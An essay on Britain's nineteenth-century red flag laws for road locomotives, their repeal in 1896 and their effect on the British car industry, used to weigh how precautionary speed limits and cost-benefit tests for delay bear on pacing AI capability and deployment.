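# What early precautionary speed limits on new technologies teach about pacing AI deployment

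## What is a precautionary speed limit, and how can we tell whether one worked?

A precautionary rule is a restriction that a government, or sometimes a body of scientists, places on a technology before anyone knows how much harm the technology will do. The best-known example is a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle with a red flag. People still cite the flag in arguments about artificial intelligence. AEI's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), a post from an American think tank, calls it a classic case of the precautionary principle. An opinion piece in DC Journal asks whether policymakers are "red flagging" AI. In a British parliamentary debate on driverless cars, one speaker wanted an effective system of regulation, but not "the man with a red flag" (Parallel Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Debate*).

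One example cannot settle whether such caution is worthwhile. We can see how one country fared under one rule, but not how it would have fared without it. People also chose this example because it ended in ridicule. Someone arguing the opposite could choose the American steamboats whose boilers kept exploding under a weak early inspection law.

Collections of examples have the same fault, because fears that came to nothing make better stories than cases where caution worked and nothing happened. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* recalls an Ohio school board that declared the steam railroad "a device of Satan", and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces a historical pattern of legal overreaction to new technologies. Anyone who collects such stories will find a pattern of overreaction.

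### Kinds of rule

A speed limit, in the narrow sense, is a cap on how fast a machine may go. Writers on AI use the phrase more broadly to mean a cap on how fast a technology's capabilities or use may grow. Governments and scientists have also slowed technologies without setting a cap.

| Kind of rule | What it restricts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on speed or power | How fast or how hard a machine may run | Four miles an hour on open roads and two in towns, Britain, 1865; maximum boiler pressures on American steamboats, 1852 |
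| Escort or crew | Who must be present while the machine runs | The walker with the flag, and a crew of at least three |
| Limit on place | Where the machine may operate | The American ban on civil supersonic flight over land |
| Inspection and licensing | Which machines and operators may work | Steamboat inspection from 1838, licences for pilots and engineers from 1852 |
| Pre-market approval | Sale, until an authority accepts the product as safe | New medicines |
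| Containment | The conditions of the work, so that an escape does little damage | Laboratories for recombinant DNA (genes spliced from one organism into another) |
| Moratorium | The activity itself, for a time | The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s |

One statute can combine several kinds of restriction; the 1865 law had a cap, an escort and a minimum crew. Some kinds let people learn much more than others. Under a cap the machines keep running, so operators still have small accidents and fix the causes, whereas a moratorium prevents both the accidents and what operators would learn from them.

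A speed limit on AI can apply to capability or to deployment. Capability pacing limits how fast companies develop more capable systems, including those they use only internally. Deployment pacing limits when, where or to whom a company may release an existing system. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, divides an AI company's computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. He describes an option suggested by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to temporarily stop improving the most capable models and use all computing power to serve customers. That would be the strictest form of capability pacing, with no deployment pacing. A company that withholds a finished model from the public while training a stronger one is pacing deployment but not capability.

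Most of the rules in the table resemble deployment pacing. The 1865 law, for example, applied on public roads but not in workshops. The recombinant DNA rules are the exception, since they governed research itself.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard reason for restricting a technology before its effects are known comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge. Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, changing it is slow and expensive. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), which applies this dilemma to AI, quotes the best-known line: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

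*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 a government could easily have altered the design and use of cars, but nobody could have predicted leaded petrol or the state of city air. The damage is now obvious but hard to undo, partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so that changing one means changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds the political reason that a widely used technology gains firms and users who want it to continue. Legal scholars use a related term, the "pacing problem", for the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) also applies the term to AI, where it does not mean a policy of slowing AI.

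Since prediction fails, Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to choose courses that are easy to correct. People should be able to discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and the mistake should do little damage while it lasts. He admitted that such flexibility is usually expensive. Croy objects that this approach still requires prediction, because a developer cannot decide how much to spend on correctability without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. For example, developers in 1908 could not have budgeted for monitoring air pollution if nobody could foresee it.

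I find no good answer to that objection in the strict version of the dilemma, but the strict version overstates human ignorance.

Croy goes on to argue that foresight comes in degrees, since forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than forecasters in 1908 could about the car. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the same point about physical hazards. A new engine still burns fuel and emits known gases, so engineers can work out much of its harm in advance. According to the article, control is hardest when the mechanism of harm is itself new, the harm depends on how people respond, or the technology is a broad and loosely defined capability. AI fits all of these descriptions fairly well.

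Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users, used to be slow, which made the dilemma less severe. According to a Brookings essay, the spindle took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, which left lawmakers plenty of time. In the same essay, Brookings reassured readers that research on human-like AI was not moving as fast as people feared. That judgement is now out of date, which shows that sceptics also rely on predictions that can be wrong.

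### A test for delay

A delay of D years is worth having if

p × H × r + L > D × (B + O)

Here p is the chance of the harm, H is its size, and r is the share of it that the rule prevents. L is the value of what people learn while they wait. On the other side, B is the benefit people forgo each year, and O is the yearly displaced harm, which an older technology keeps doing because the new one has not replaced it. All the amounts must be in the same unit, such as money or lives.

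In an invented example, a firm's engineers estimate a 10 percent chance that its new household battery has a hidden fault that would cause $20 billion of fire damage once the battery is common. Two years of testing would prevent half of that damage and yield knowledge worth $0.5 billion. Each year of delay costs households $0.6 billion in lost savings, and the petrol generators the battery would have replaced cause another $0.1 billion of damage.

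The left side is 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 + 0.5, or $1.5 billion, and the right side is 2 × (0.6 + 0.1), or $1.4 billion, so the delay is worth having by a small margin. If the testers learn nothing of wider use, L is zero, the left side falls to $1 billion and the delay is a mistake. If L is zero but the fault would cause $200 billion of damage, the left side becomes $10 billion, and the delay would be worth having even if the chance of a fault were only 2 percent.

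Collingridge would have rejected this calculation, because he held that people deciding about a young technology act under ignorance, without usable probabilities, and so cannot maximise expected gain. This is a good reason not to trust a small difference, such as 1.5 against 1.4. But people who favour or oppose a delay are already guessing at these quantities, and writing the guesses down at least shows which ones they disagree about.

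A large H is also easy to abuse, since a big enough imagined disaster seems to justify almost any delay. The r term limits this, because the size of the harm makes no difference if waiting prevents none of it.

Gan's model shows how r could be zero or negative for AI. He separates the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, which builds up month by month, from the danger of advancing to a stronger one, which depends on the size of the advance and not on its speed. A slowdown alone leaves the second danger unchanged and adds months of the first, so r is negative. Delay helps only if safety researchers use the time to develop protections. In Gan's numerical scenario, a company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its normal development path while its spare computing power still goes to safety. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent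 to 8 percent, which makes r about 0.89. Customers lose all the value of the service for the first two years, and 13 percent of its total value over five years.

Those figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 75 percent, and on the assumption that safety research is at least as productive as Gan's lower bound. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured that productivity.

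L is just as hard to measure. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting, which happens as time passes, from learning by doing, which happens as people scale a technology up. Some side effects take years to appear no matter how many people use the product, but others appear only with use, so a rule that prevents use also keeps people from discovering them. L therefore has to be net of the learning that the limit prevents, and it can be negative.

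They propose a cap on how far a firm may scale up in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case result when the regulator does not know what the firm knows. In their model, scaling up is irreversible and the firm is more willing to gamble than society is. If even that firm chooses to stay below the cap, society gains from its caution, so the regulator only needs to stop it from going too fast. They leave open where to set the cap.

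Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. Their point about learning is good, but the absence of harm so far is weaker evidence, since a gamble with poor odds can still succeed.

B, on the right side of the test, is smaller than it looks if users would have waited anyway, because the limit then blocks few firms from doing what they had planned. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms adopting AI, shows that faster expected progress can make full deployment today less attractive than waiting for a better system. The effect reverses when firms learn enough from real use, or when a system they install now will capture most of the later improvements.

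O, the harm that a new technology displaces, is the term people most often forget. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that the status quo may be as risky as the new technology. For the early car, the displaced harm was horse accidents and fouled streets. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives figures for electricity. The Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, and projections put later cancer deaths at about 4,000. Respiratory illness from coal-fired power killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, more than the roughly 12,100 that three Chernobyls would have killed that year. The comparison leaves out the land and homes that people around Chernobyl had to abandon, but it shows how large a familiar harm can grow without alarming anyone.

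Some models of AI release use similar accounting. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) concerns open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and run. It counts a loss for each year that a developer holds a model back, and it also subtracts the harm that accumulates before release, since withholding a model does not stop all harm.

### The missing comparison

To judge whether a rule worked, we have to compare what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, and the evidence is lopsided because the rule's burdens appear in accounts and complaints, while a disaster it prevents leaves no wreck or inquest.

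The Fukushima reactor failures of 2011 show how hard it is to tell whether a precaution worked. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, projected deaths from radiation round to zero, partly because the authorities evacuated the surrounding communities so aggressively. The disruption of the evacuation killed roughly fifty ill and elderly people. Those deaths were recorded, but the number of lives the evacuation saved can only be estimated with models. The safety record of nuclear power as a whole is also hard to interpret, because it is far better than people feared in the 1970s, which could mean that the fears were exaggerated or that the precautions worked. The article gives much of the credit to precautions, such as layers of backup equipment and a small number of closely watched sites, but we could not tell which explanation is right from the death toll alone.

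Technologies also improve while rules are in force. Parliament wrote the 1865 law for steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons. By the time it dropped the flag requirement in 1896, inventors had built motor cars weighing about one ton. We would learn little from a good safety record for those cars about whether the steam engines had needed a flag. A government can also take credit for a fall in accidents that better engineering would have produced anyway. But sometimes engineers make an improvement only because a rule forced them to, and then the improvement is an effect of the rule.

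Historians can't observe what would have happened without a rule, but they have some partial substitutes. They can compare neighbouring places with different rules, though such places usually differ in other ways too. They can look for a sudden change in deaths when a rule begins or ends, which works best if the machines stay the same while the rule changes abruptly. They can also ask what the people who made the rule had reason to believe at the time. Like fire insurance, a rule can be a reasonable precaution even if the feared harm never happens, but keeping it after the risk has gone is a mistake.

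## What did Britain's red flag laws require, and what harm were they meant to prevent?

Steam carriages appeared on British roads about thirty years before Parliament set a national speed limit for them. In 1834, according to the Solicitors Journal, the engineer Walter Hancock's steam coach was carrying passengers in London at 15 to 20 miles an hour. Builders of that period tried hard not to annoy anyone, burning coke to avoid smoke, muffling the exhaust and hiding the moving parts from oncoming traffic. The regular passengers who testified to a House of Commons committee in 1831 all said that the carriages very seldom frightened horses, even on the crowded roads around London.

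Tolls were a more immediate obstacle than speed rules. Turnpike trusts, the local bodies that maintained main roads, charged vehicles at their gates under local Acts of Parliament. *Gurney Drag* (2026), an account of early steam carriages, reports that some horse-coach proprietors obtained local Acts with tolls so heavy that steam could not compete, and that opponents put loose stones in the carriages' way. Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, includes an MP's 1877 account of a passenger engine that ran near Glasgow in 1834 or 1835. He said the road's trustees raised the tolls and then covered the road with broken stone, which shattered the wheels every day, so the operators made new ones every night. Finally the boiler burst and killed all the passengers. The MP blamed the trustees for all of it, but the explosion also gave people good reason to be nervous of steam.

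Tolls only partly explain why these carriages failed. Punitive tolls were at their worst around 1831 and eased within a few years, and on many major routes they were never a problem. But enough survived that Parliament complained, in the preamble to the *Locomotive Act 1861*, of local tolls that "are or may be prohibitory" of steam.

### From toll relief to the red flag

By 1861 the "locomotives" covered by these Acts were mostly traction engines, heavy and slow steam engines that hauled wagons or worked ploughs. In 1857 one pulled a train of loaded wagons 85 miles over English roads in three days. Contractors moved ploughing engines from farm to farm, and the engine makers wanted a clear right to use the roads at a fair toll.

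Under the 1861 Act, a turnpike trust could charge no more for every two tons of engine than the Act's toll scale allowed for one horse, so the most it could charge a twelve-ton engine was the toll for six horses. The Act, which steam promoters had worked to get, also set Britain's first national speed limit for road engines and the first limits on their size and crew. Nicholson (1982), in *The Losing Battle, 1861–81*, found that the immediate result was faster growth in the number of road steamers. That August, a new company offered the public £30,000 worth of shares and emphasized the equal tolls in its prospectus.

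One section of the act let the Home Secretary restrict engines in any district where local people showed that the engines were dangerous or inconvenient. He told the Commons in 1865 that he had never forbidden them outright, but that in several places he had confined them to the night, generally from ten or eleven o'clock until six or seven (Hansard for 26 April). Lord Kinnaird, who had two engines and farms five miles apart, said such an order would make him give the engines up, because it was so hard to get them into a field in the dark. The Earl of Hardwicke, arguing in the Lords for his own 1865 bill, claimed that the orders had "almost entirely put a stop to" a valuable form of haulage (Hansard). The Home Secretary's account was milder.

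The 1865 Act replaced the Home Secretary's power with fixed rules for every engine. Parliament amended those rules for England in 1878.

| Rule | 1861 | 1865 | 1878 (England) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed on open roads | 10 mph | 4 mph | 4 mph |
| Speed in towns and villages | 5 mph | 2 mph | 2 mph |
| Largest engine without special permission | 7 feet wide, 12 tons | 9 feet wide, 14 tons | 9 feet wide, 14 tons |
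| Minimum crew | Two, or three with more than two wagons | Three, or four with more than two wagons | As in 1865 |
| Person walking ahead | None | At least 60 yards ahead, with a red flag | At least 20 yards ahead, no flag |
| Who could restrict hours | The Home Secretary | Town authorities | Town and county authorities, for up to eight hours a day |

In 1865 Parliament allowed bigger engines but lowered their speed limit. It also banned sounding the whistle "for any Purpose whatever" and required the driver to stop at once if anyone with a horse raised a hand. Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore* reprints the clauses on whistles and stopping.

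The flag seems to have been a late addition. The Commons debated the man walking ahead at length in April without mentioning a flag. Members voted by 90 to 32 that he should be *not more* than sixty yards ahead. One argued that a driver would often lose sight of a man 100 yards away, and another that at that distance he might as well be in the next parish. In the Lords, the Earl of Carnarvon pointed out that this wording let the man walk five yards ahead and give no useful warning. He also described the man as signalling with his hand. The Lords sent the bill to a select committee in June, and by the time it became law on 5 July the distance was "not less than Sixty Yards" and the man had to carry a red flag. The select committee probably made both changes, since a flag makes more sense once the man has to stay so far in front.

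In England, Parliament repealed the flag requirement in 1878. Section 29 of the *Highways and Locomotives (Amendment) Act 1878* replaced the whole paragraph that contained it, and the new paragraph required only that someone walk at least twenty yards ahead and help with horses "in case of need". Some counties kept demanding flags in their own byelaws, though they had no power to, and West Sussex wanted one man with a flag in front and another behind. These byelaws may explain why *Keeping Order* (Clapton, 2004) says that Parliament made the flag optional for local councils in 1878 and that few chose to abolish it. The Act gave councils no such option. Mental Floss also differs from the statute, dating the end of the flag to 1896. The walker and the speed limits stayed until that year, when Parliament exempted light vehicles.

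### Horses, lanes and bridges

Members mainly feared that engines would frighten horses, which could rear or bolt, throwing their riders or overturning carriages. In 1856 a team of horses swerved at the sight of an early traction engine and dragged a load of grain into soft ground. The machines had also become more of a nuisance since the 1830s. Traction engines had tall chimneys, burned coal and let out steam in unmuffled blasts.

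Narrow lanes made this more dangerous. The Home Secretary called the engines "formidable affairs in narrow lanes" and said fatal accidents had occurred, without saying how many. An engine could now be nine feet wide, and some lanes were only twelve or fourteen. One member proposed confining engines to roads at least twenty feet wide, but another replied that this would keep them out of Devon and Somerset, and the proposal failed. Others worried about weak country bridges.

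The argument for having a man walk ahead was that a carriage driven fast along a narrow lane could reach the engine before anyone had time to stop. If an engine is moving at four miles an hour and a carriage is trotting towards it at eight, the carriage driver has about ten seconds between passing a man sixty yards ahead and meeting the engine. At twenty yards, the distance set in 1878, he has a little over three seconds. Sending a man ahead was a sensible precaution against this kind of accident, provided he did his job. One member thought he would usually be chatting with the man on the engine unless the law compelled him to go ahead.

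Some people doubted that the danger was serious. One MP had a certificate from the authorities in Rochester and Chatham stating that engines had used their streets for seven years without an accident. The Earl of Caithness had driven one 160 miles, from Inverness to John o'Groats, and said he had not frightened a single horse. He blamed horses' fright on the carters, who seized the horse's head and shook it when they saw an engine coming. But he still supported having a man sixty yards in front of the engine.

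The MP for Tower Hamlets, in east London, made the sharpest objection to the speed limit. He said slower engines would obstruct other traffic more, and that in London ten miles an hour might be better than two. The arithmetic supports him on obstruction, since an engine and its wagons take half an hour to cover a mile of street at two miles an hour and six minutes at ten. But he had no evidence that a heavy engine could travel safely through a crowded street at ten.

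Another member thought the public's real protection was making owners pay for accidents. The Commons kept the rules and added a clause preserving the right to sue.

### Who wanted the 1865 Act?

Owners of horse-drawn coaches did help to obtain the tolls of the 1830s, but the common claim that they and the railway companies were behind the restrictions fits the 1865 Act much less well. The Act's full title, recorded in the Canal & River Trust's *An Act for further regulating the use of Locomotives*, ends with "for agricultural and other purposes". Its sponsors presented the bill as a way to let farmers use engines by day again, and Lord Kinnaird thought it "absolutely necessary" for that reason.

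Several opponents attacked the bill for being too lenient. Viscount Melville at first wanted to reject it because it took away the Home Secretary's power, and Carnarvon said it would reduce safety. At the third reading in the Commons, a Mr Greenwood tried to defeat it, arguing that engines would do great damage if they could travel on every kind of road (Hansard for 15 May). These objections would be surprising if railway interests had written the Act to keep steam off the roads.

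In the debates, the pressure came from farmers and engine owners, though railway or coaching interests may have lobbied privately. The farmers and owners accepted a lower speed and a third crew member in exchange for daytime use. The lower speed was a small sacrifice, since the engine that covered 85 miles in three days averaged about 28 miles a day, which takes seven hours at four miles an hour. The extra wage was probably a bigger burden on a short trip between farms.

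### Did the rules prevent accidents?

Nobody measured whether the red flag laws prevented accidents. London's police left no accident figures from before 1865, the year of the Act, so the later figures can't be compared with earlier ones. Harvey's *Traffic Accidents in London in the Later 19th Century* reprints the return for 1865, which lists 140 people run over and killed in the Metropolitan Police district and attributes all the deaths to horses being driven or led. But the form had columns only for horses, so it can't show that engines killed nobody. Most traction engines worked in the countryside, and Harvey's national total of 1,508 road deaths in 1869 is not divided by type of vehicle.

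These figures do show how dangerous the existing traffic was. Steam haulage might have prevented some of that harm, since Caithness estimated that one engine could pull as much as thirty or forty horses. But engines pulling wagons between farms did not replace London cabs, so it would be wrong to attribute many of the 140 deaths to the Act.

Harvey also points out that a heavy wheel passing over someone's body does about as much damage at four miles an hour as at forty. A low speed limit on a fourteen-ton engine could therefore save lives mainly by giving people time to get out of the way, and much less by making accidents milder.

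In April 1873 an MP named Cawley proposed raising the speed limits to eight miles an hour in the country and five in towns, and ending the flag requirement. The Home Secretary, Henry Bruce, agreed that engines had improved and that the law needed some change, but said that no government department could supply the necessary information (Hansard, 23 April). He worried about engines passing at eight miles an hour through village streets where children played. Within a week the Commons appointed a select committee to examine the effects of engines on public roads and the restrictions that safety required.

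That committee produced the best evidence there is, and MPs discussed it in June 1877, when Colonel Chaplin introduced another bill to relax the rules. Chaplin said that even witnesses who opposed road engines had admitted that horses soon got used to the sight and sound of the engines. He also said the evidence showed that the red flag itself frightened horses. Another member replied that twelve of the fifteen witnesses had an interest in making or promoting engines. That is a good reason to discount those witnesses' general optimism, but not the admission, which came from opponents of the engines. Several MPs said from their own experience that horses got used to the engines, though one had known horses that never did.

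If horses did learn by meeting engines, the old night-time orders were a poor precaution, because they kept the two apart. Koh and Sanguanmoo identified the same problem with limits that prevent learning by doing, though in this case it was the horses that had to learn. The 1865 rules were absurd in some ways, but they did allow engines out by day, when most of the horses were on the road.

Traction engines spread despite the rules. Chaplin reported that manufacturers all said use had grown faster in the previous five years than ever before. One MP said that the engines were nearly as common as carriers' carts in Kent, although Warwickshire had very few. Neither gave a total, and we cannot tell from this growth how many more engines there would have been without the rules.

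By then members were arguing at least as much about road repairs as about safety. One said that maintaining a road he knew had cost £23 a mile before an engine began using it and now cost £119. Another thought the weight of the engines generally improved the roads. One opponent of the bill said accidents were frequent, again without giving a figure. Chaplin thought bicycles were more dangerous than engines.

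By then the flag had been reduced to what one speaker called "a coloured rag on a little stick". Chaplin's bill would have replaced it with a red band around the walker's hat, bearing the word "Locomotive" in white letters. He withdrew the bill, and the following year Parliament abolished the flag in England without replacing it.

The speed limit survived, and it mattered more for vehicles that hardly existed yet. In the same debate, an MP hoped soon to see light passenger engines on the roads, travelling at nine or ten miles an hour. The 1861 Act would have allowed this, but the rules written for fourteen-ton traction engines limited them to the pace of the man walking in front.

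## How were the red flag laws repealed, and did they cost Britain a car industry?

Parliament's definition of a locomotive had no minimum weight. The *Locomotive Act 1861* covered anything "propelled by Steam or any other than Animal Power", and the later Acts were just as broad. The drafters considered small engines, requiring tyres at least three inches wide on any engine of three tons or less, but they made no provision for a motorised machine that its rider could also pedal.

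Such a machine, the Parkyns-Bateman tricycle, appeared in 1881. According to Motorcycle Timeline's *1880-1889*, an enthusiasts' history, it was a pedal tricycle with a small steam engine that burned petrol to heat its boiler. It ran well at a cycle show and orders came in. In a test case, magistrates then fined Sir Thomas Parkyns, who had sponsored the machine, one shilling for riding it faster than walking pace. He appealed, arguing that light tricycles had not existed when Parliament passed the law, and lost. Lord Harris, who took the repeal bill through the House of Lords in 1896, said this meant that any vehicle not propelled by a man's legs or a horse's was treated as a locomotive (Hansard). A motor tricycle therefore needed three attendants, one of them walking ahead.

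The law's wording left the judges little choice. Parliament had a better chance to avoid the problem in 1878, when it rewrote the rules a year after an MP had told it to expect light passenger engines. After the tricycle ruling, Parliament left the definition unchanged for another fifteen years, probably because hardly anyone in Britain owned a vehicle that a change would have helped.

### The campaign for repeal

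In Germany, Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler built the first practical petrol vehicles in 1885 and 1886. In May 1895 the MP Dadabhai Naoroji told the Commons that petrol and electric vehicles ran freely in Paris, and asked whether the government would allow them in Britain (Hansard). George Shaw-Lefevre, president of the Local Government Board, which supervised local councils, promised a bill.

Shaw-Lefevre introduced the bill on 17 June. Its one clause exempted vehicles of up to two tons that did not pull anything. He had hoped to go further, but the County Councils Association wanted more time to consult its members (Hansard). The Liberal government fell later that month, and the bill did not get past its first reading.

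A few wealthy enthusiasts then started driving foreign cars on British roads. Grace's Guide's *Timeline* lists Evelyn Ellis's car, in July 1895, as the first petrol car imported into Britain and Sir David Salomons's, in September, as the second. Henry Hewetson may have imported a Benz earlier, in November 1894. In August 1895 the MP J. Cumming Macdona told the Commons that Ellis had driven 56 miles in five and a half hours (Hansard). That is an average of about ten miles an hour, two and a half times the legal limit.

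Salomons was the mayor of Tunbridge Wells and had built an electric tricycle in the 1870s. In October he held a show of horseless carriages there, with five exhibits. The showground was too soft for them, so he led them onto the public road, where the horses reportedly took no notice. By December he and other supporters had formed the Self-Propelled Traffic Association to press for a change in the law. Grace's Guide's *The Autocar 1895/12/14*, an index to a new motoring magazine, lists Ellis, Macdona and Shaw-Lefevre among the names in the issue that reported the association's formation, along with Parkyns, who had been fined fourteen years earlier.

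The police enforced the law inconsistently. Ellis tried to provoke a prosecution and failed, but magistrates fined John Henry Knight, who had built his own small petrol car, that October. In January 1896 a constable in Kent saw William Arnold's Benz pass his cottage at about eight miles an hour, set off after it and caught it half an hour later. Arnold's fines and costs came to more than £4. Motor Sport's *Red Flag* (2014) points out that the constable complained about the missing attendants but not about a missing flag, so he apparently knew that Parliament had dropped the flag in 1878. Two ministers, Lord Harris and Shaw-Lefevre's Conservative successor Henry Chaplin, wrongly told Parliament in 1896 that the man in front still had to carry one.

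Harry Lawson, a company promoter, stood to profit from repeal. His British Motor Syndicate, floated in November 1895, set out to buy every "master patent" so that nobody could make a car in Britain without paying it a large royalty (Autocar's *From the archive*). Those patents would earn very little while the law kept cars off the road, so Lawson needed repeal, but he did not want an open market afterwards. On 22 August 1896, eight days after the repeal bill became law, his company used the front cover of *The Autocar* to threaten anyone who infringed its patents.

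### The Act of 1896

Parliament left the old Acts in force and took light vehicles out of them. UK Parliament's *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* created a class called the "light locomotive", with three conditions:

- The vehicle had to weigh under three tons unladen.
- It could pull no more than one other vehicle, and the two together could not exceed four tons.
- Its construction had to prevent smoke or visible vapour, except from a temporary or accidental cause.

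A vehicle that met these conditions legally counted as a carriage. It had to carry a bell or similar device, and a lamp at night. County councils could keep it off weak bridges, and the Local Government Board could regulate its construction and use.

Lord Harris admitted that the government had drafted the bill "in the dark", because nobody in Britain had experience of such vehicles. The weight limit shows how much they were guessing. Harris first proposed two tons, which would have covered most vehicles then in use on the Continent but excluded the electric omnibuses that promoters said they were ready to run in London. The Lords doubled the limit to four tons, and the final figure was three. In the Commons, Henry Hobhouse had wanted to go back to two and start with small-scale experiments, since a select committee had heard that heavy engines could badly damage country roads and bridges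 (Hansard).

Neither the 1895 bill nor the original 1896 bill contained a speed limit, so drivers would have come under the existing law against "furious driving". On 30 July 1896 the MP H. C. F. Luttrell said this would not work because policemen judged furious driving partly by how hard the horse was working, and a motor runs as smoothly at one speed as at another (Hansard). He proposed a maximum of 14 miles an hour. Several members wanted ten. Captain Bethell opposed any fixed figure because he expected the machines to get lighter and better.

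The Solicitor General suggested the compromise that became law, a maximum of 14 mph with power for the Board to set a lower limit. The Board chose 12. A month earlier, the former minister A. J. Mundella had urged the Commons to keep speed out of the statute so that the rules could change as the invention developed. The compromise met only half of his request. The Board could lower the limit whenever it liked, but raising it above 14 mph, however good brakes became, required another Act, which Parliament passed in 1903.

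The Act came into force on 14 November 1896, and Lawson organised a run of cars from London to Brighton to celebrate. One passenger, whose account is at the Revs Institute, held a staff with a Union Jack at the top and a red flag torn into ribbons below it.

### Did the laws hold back British cars?

Marsden (2015), in *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects*, quotes a writer who held that the 1865 Act "effectively stopped innovation" in British self-propelled vehicles for more than 25 years. Shaw-Lefevre similarly told the Commons at the time that the law "practically prohibited" the Paris carriages he had described. Chaplin called England "greatly behind other countries" and said that foreigners owned the chief patents. Both men were trying to pass a bill, but the facts supported them. Autocar estimates that Britain had perhaps six cars in 1895 and no British manufacturer. Nicholson (1982),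 in *The Birth of a Giant, 1862–93*, writes that Britain had led for a century and now followed others.

The behaviour of individual firms is better evidence than the speeches. James Roots built a two-stroke motor tricycle in 1892 and exported all his output to France to avoid British law, according to Motorcycle Timeline. The company that took over Daimler's British interests in 1893 planned to put the engines in boats (Grace's Guide). This suggests that the roads were closed to them, since boats would otherwise be an odd use for the best road engine in Europe.

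The dates rule out a delay of 25 years, at least for cars. The petrol car did not exist until twenty years after the 1865 Act, so the law could have delayed it by ten or eleven years at most. For much of that time there was little to delay, because design improved slowly until 1894, when a newspaper organised a trial run from Paris to Rouen (1911 *Encyclopædia Britannica*, StudyLight copy). But *An American and European Technological Difference* (Foreman-Peck, 2019) reports that Levassor, of the French firm Panhard et Levassor, had sold cars to six doctors, five travelling salesmen and three insurance agents as early as 1893. A doctor in Britain had no use for a car that had to follow a man on foot, so British makers could not compete for such customers until the end of 1896. On those dates, the law explains a delay of about four years, or perhaps six if British makers would have started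 as early as the French.

Germany is a useful comparison for judging whether four years could have been enough to lose an industry, because its officials also restricted cars. They thought the railways were good enough, and Foreman-Peck found only 24 private motor vehicles registered in Berlin in 1900. In Mainz, the council refused to let a large company run motor cabs. Benz still made 600 cars in 1900, since makers in Western Europe could sell across borders. Restrictions at home therefore did not have to put a manufacturer out of business. But the German restrictions left Benz more room than the British law left Knight. Quite a number of petrol cars were on the streets of Mannheim, where Benz had his works, and an engineer who cannot drive his prototype faster than four miles an hour will learn very little about it.

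The economic historian Foreman-Peck argues that safety legislation held back the early British industry first and patents did so afterwards, which left much of the market to French imports. In February 1900, more than three years after repeal, the early motorist John Scott Montagu blamed the industry's troubles on unsound finance and company boards without practical motorists, and said the patents Lawson had bought were "of little or no value" (Veteran Car Run's *Unsound Finance*). If the law had been the only obstacle, British makers should have been doing better by then. But the law did contribute to some of the patent trouble, because British firms would have owned more of the patents if they had started earlier.

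Other explanations have nothing to do with the law. Britain had cheap coal and efficient steam engines, so its engineers had less reason to work on petrol ones. Most of its large engineering firms stayed out of car making. The bicycle makers of Coventry had the workshops and skilled men to build cars, but they were busy making bicycles. Thoms and Donelly, in *The Coventry Motor-Car Industry*, describe 1896 as the peak of the cycle boom. Edward Butler had built a petrol tricycle by 1888, but it took him years to make it reliable and he lacked the capital to produce it. Investors might have been more willing to fund him if the law had not restricted its use, so his case does not clearly show whether the law was to blame.

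France also had excellent roads, while the United States had only about 200 miles of paved road outside its cities. American makers were slow to adopt the petrol car, even though they were not subject to Britain's red flag law. Foreman-Peck attributes this to a scattered market in which engineers learned little from one another, a 45 percent tariff that kept out competitors, and cheap fuel, which favoured steam cars.

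Output before the First World War shows that a country's early rank in car production did little to determine its later rank. The 1900 figures come from Foreman-Peck and cover only some makers. The 1913 figures come from *1913 Automotive Facts and Figures* in Grace's Guide, and the British total includes commercial vehicles.

| Country | 1900 | 1913 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France | About 2,400 petrol cars from the three main makers | 45,000 |
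| Germany | 600 from Benz | 23,000 |
| United States | Fewer than 1,200 petrol cars, and 1,681 steam cars | About 400,000 |
| Britain | No comparable figure | 34,000 |

By 1913 Britain was making more vehicles than Germany, where the petrol car began, and three for every four made in France. *1914 Automotive Facts and Figures*, from Grace's Guide, lists 132,000 private cars in use in Britain in 1914, less than twenty years after there were perhaps six. If the red flag laws had done permanent damage, Britain would probably have been well behind both France and Germany.

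The wide gap between the British and American car industries opened after repeal. Henry Ford's company, founded in 1903, made 1,700 cars in its first year and 248,307 ten years later (Lewchuk 1989, *Fordist Technology and Britain*). In between, it switched to interchangeable parts, special-purpose machines and finally the moving assembly line. Lewchuk argues that British managers could have copied these methods but were unwilling to take the same control over how fast their men worked. Other historians point to Britain's smaller market and its cheap skilled labour.

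The economic historian S. B. Saul compiled 1913 production figures for individual car makers in Britain, which Grace's Guide reprints with later corrections. The figures fit an explanation based on production methods. Ford was the largest producer, assembling 6,139 cars from American kits, while the other 29 makers on the list averaged about 800 vehicles each. By then, British firms had been legally free to build cars in large numbers for seventeen years.

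The laws probably set British car makers back several years and deprived them of most of their home market in the 1890s, but it is hard to find any effect on the size of the industry by 1913.

### What the laws did to steam

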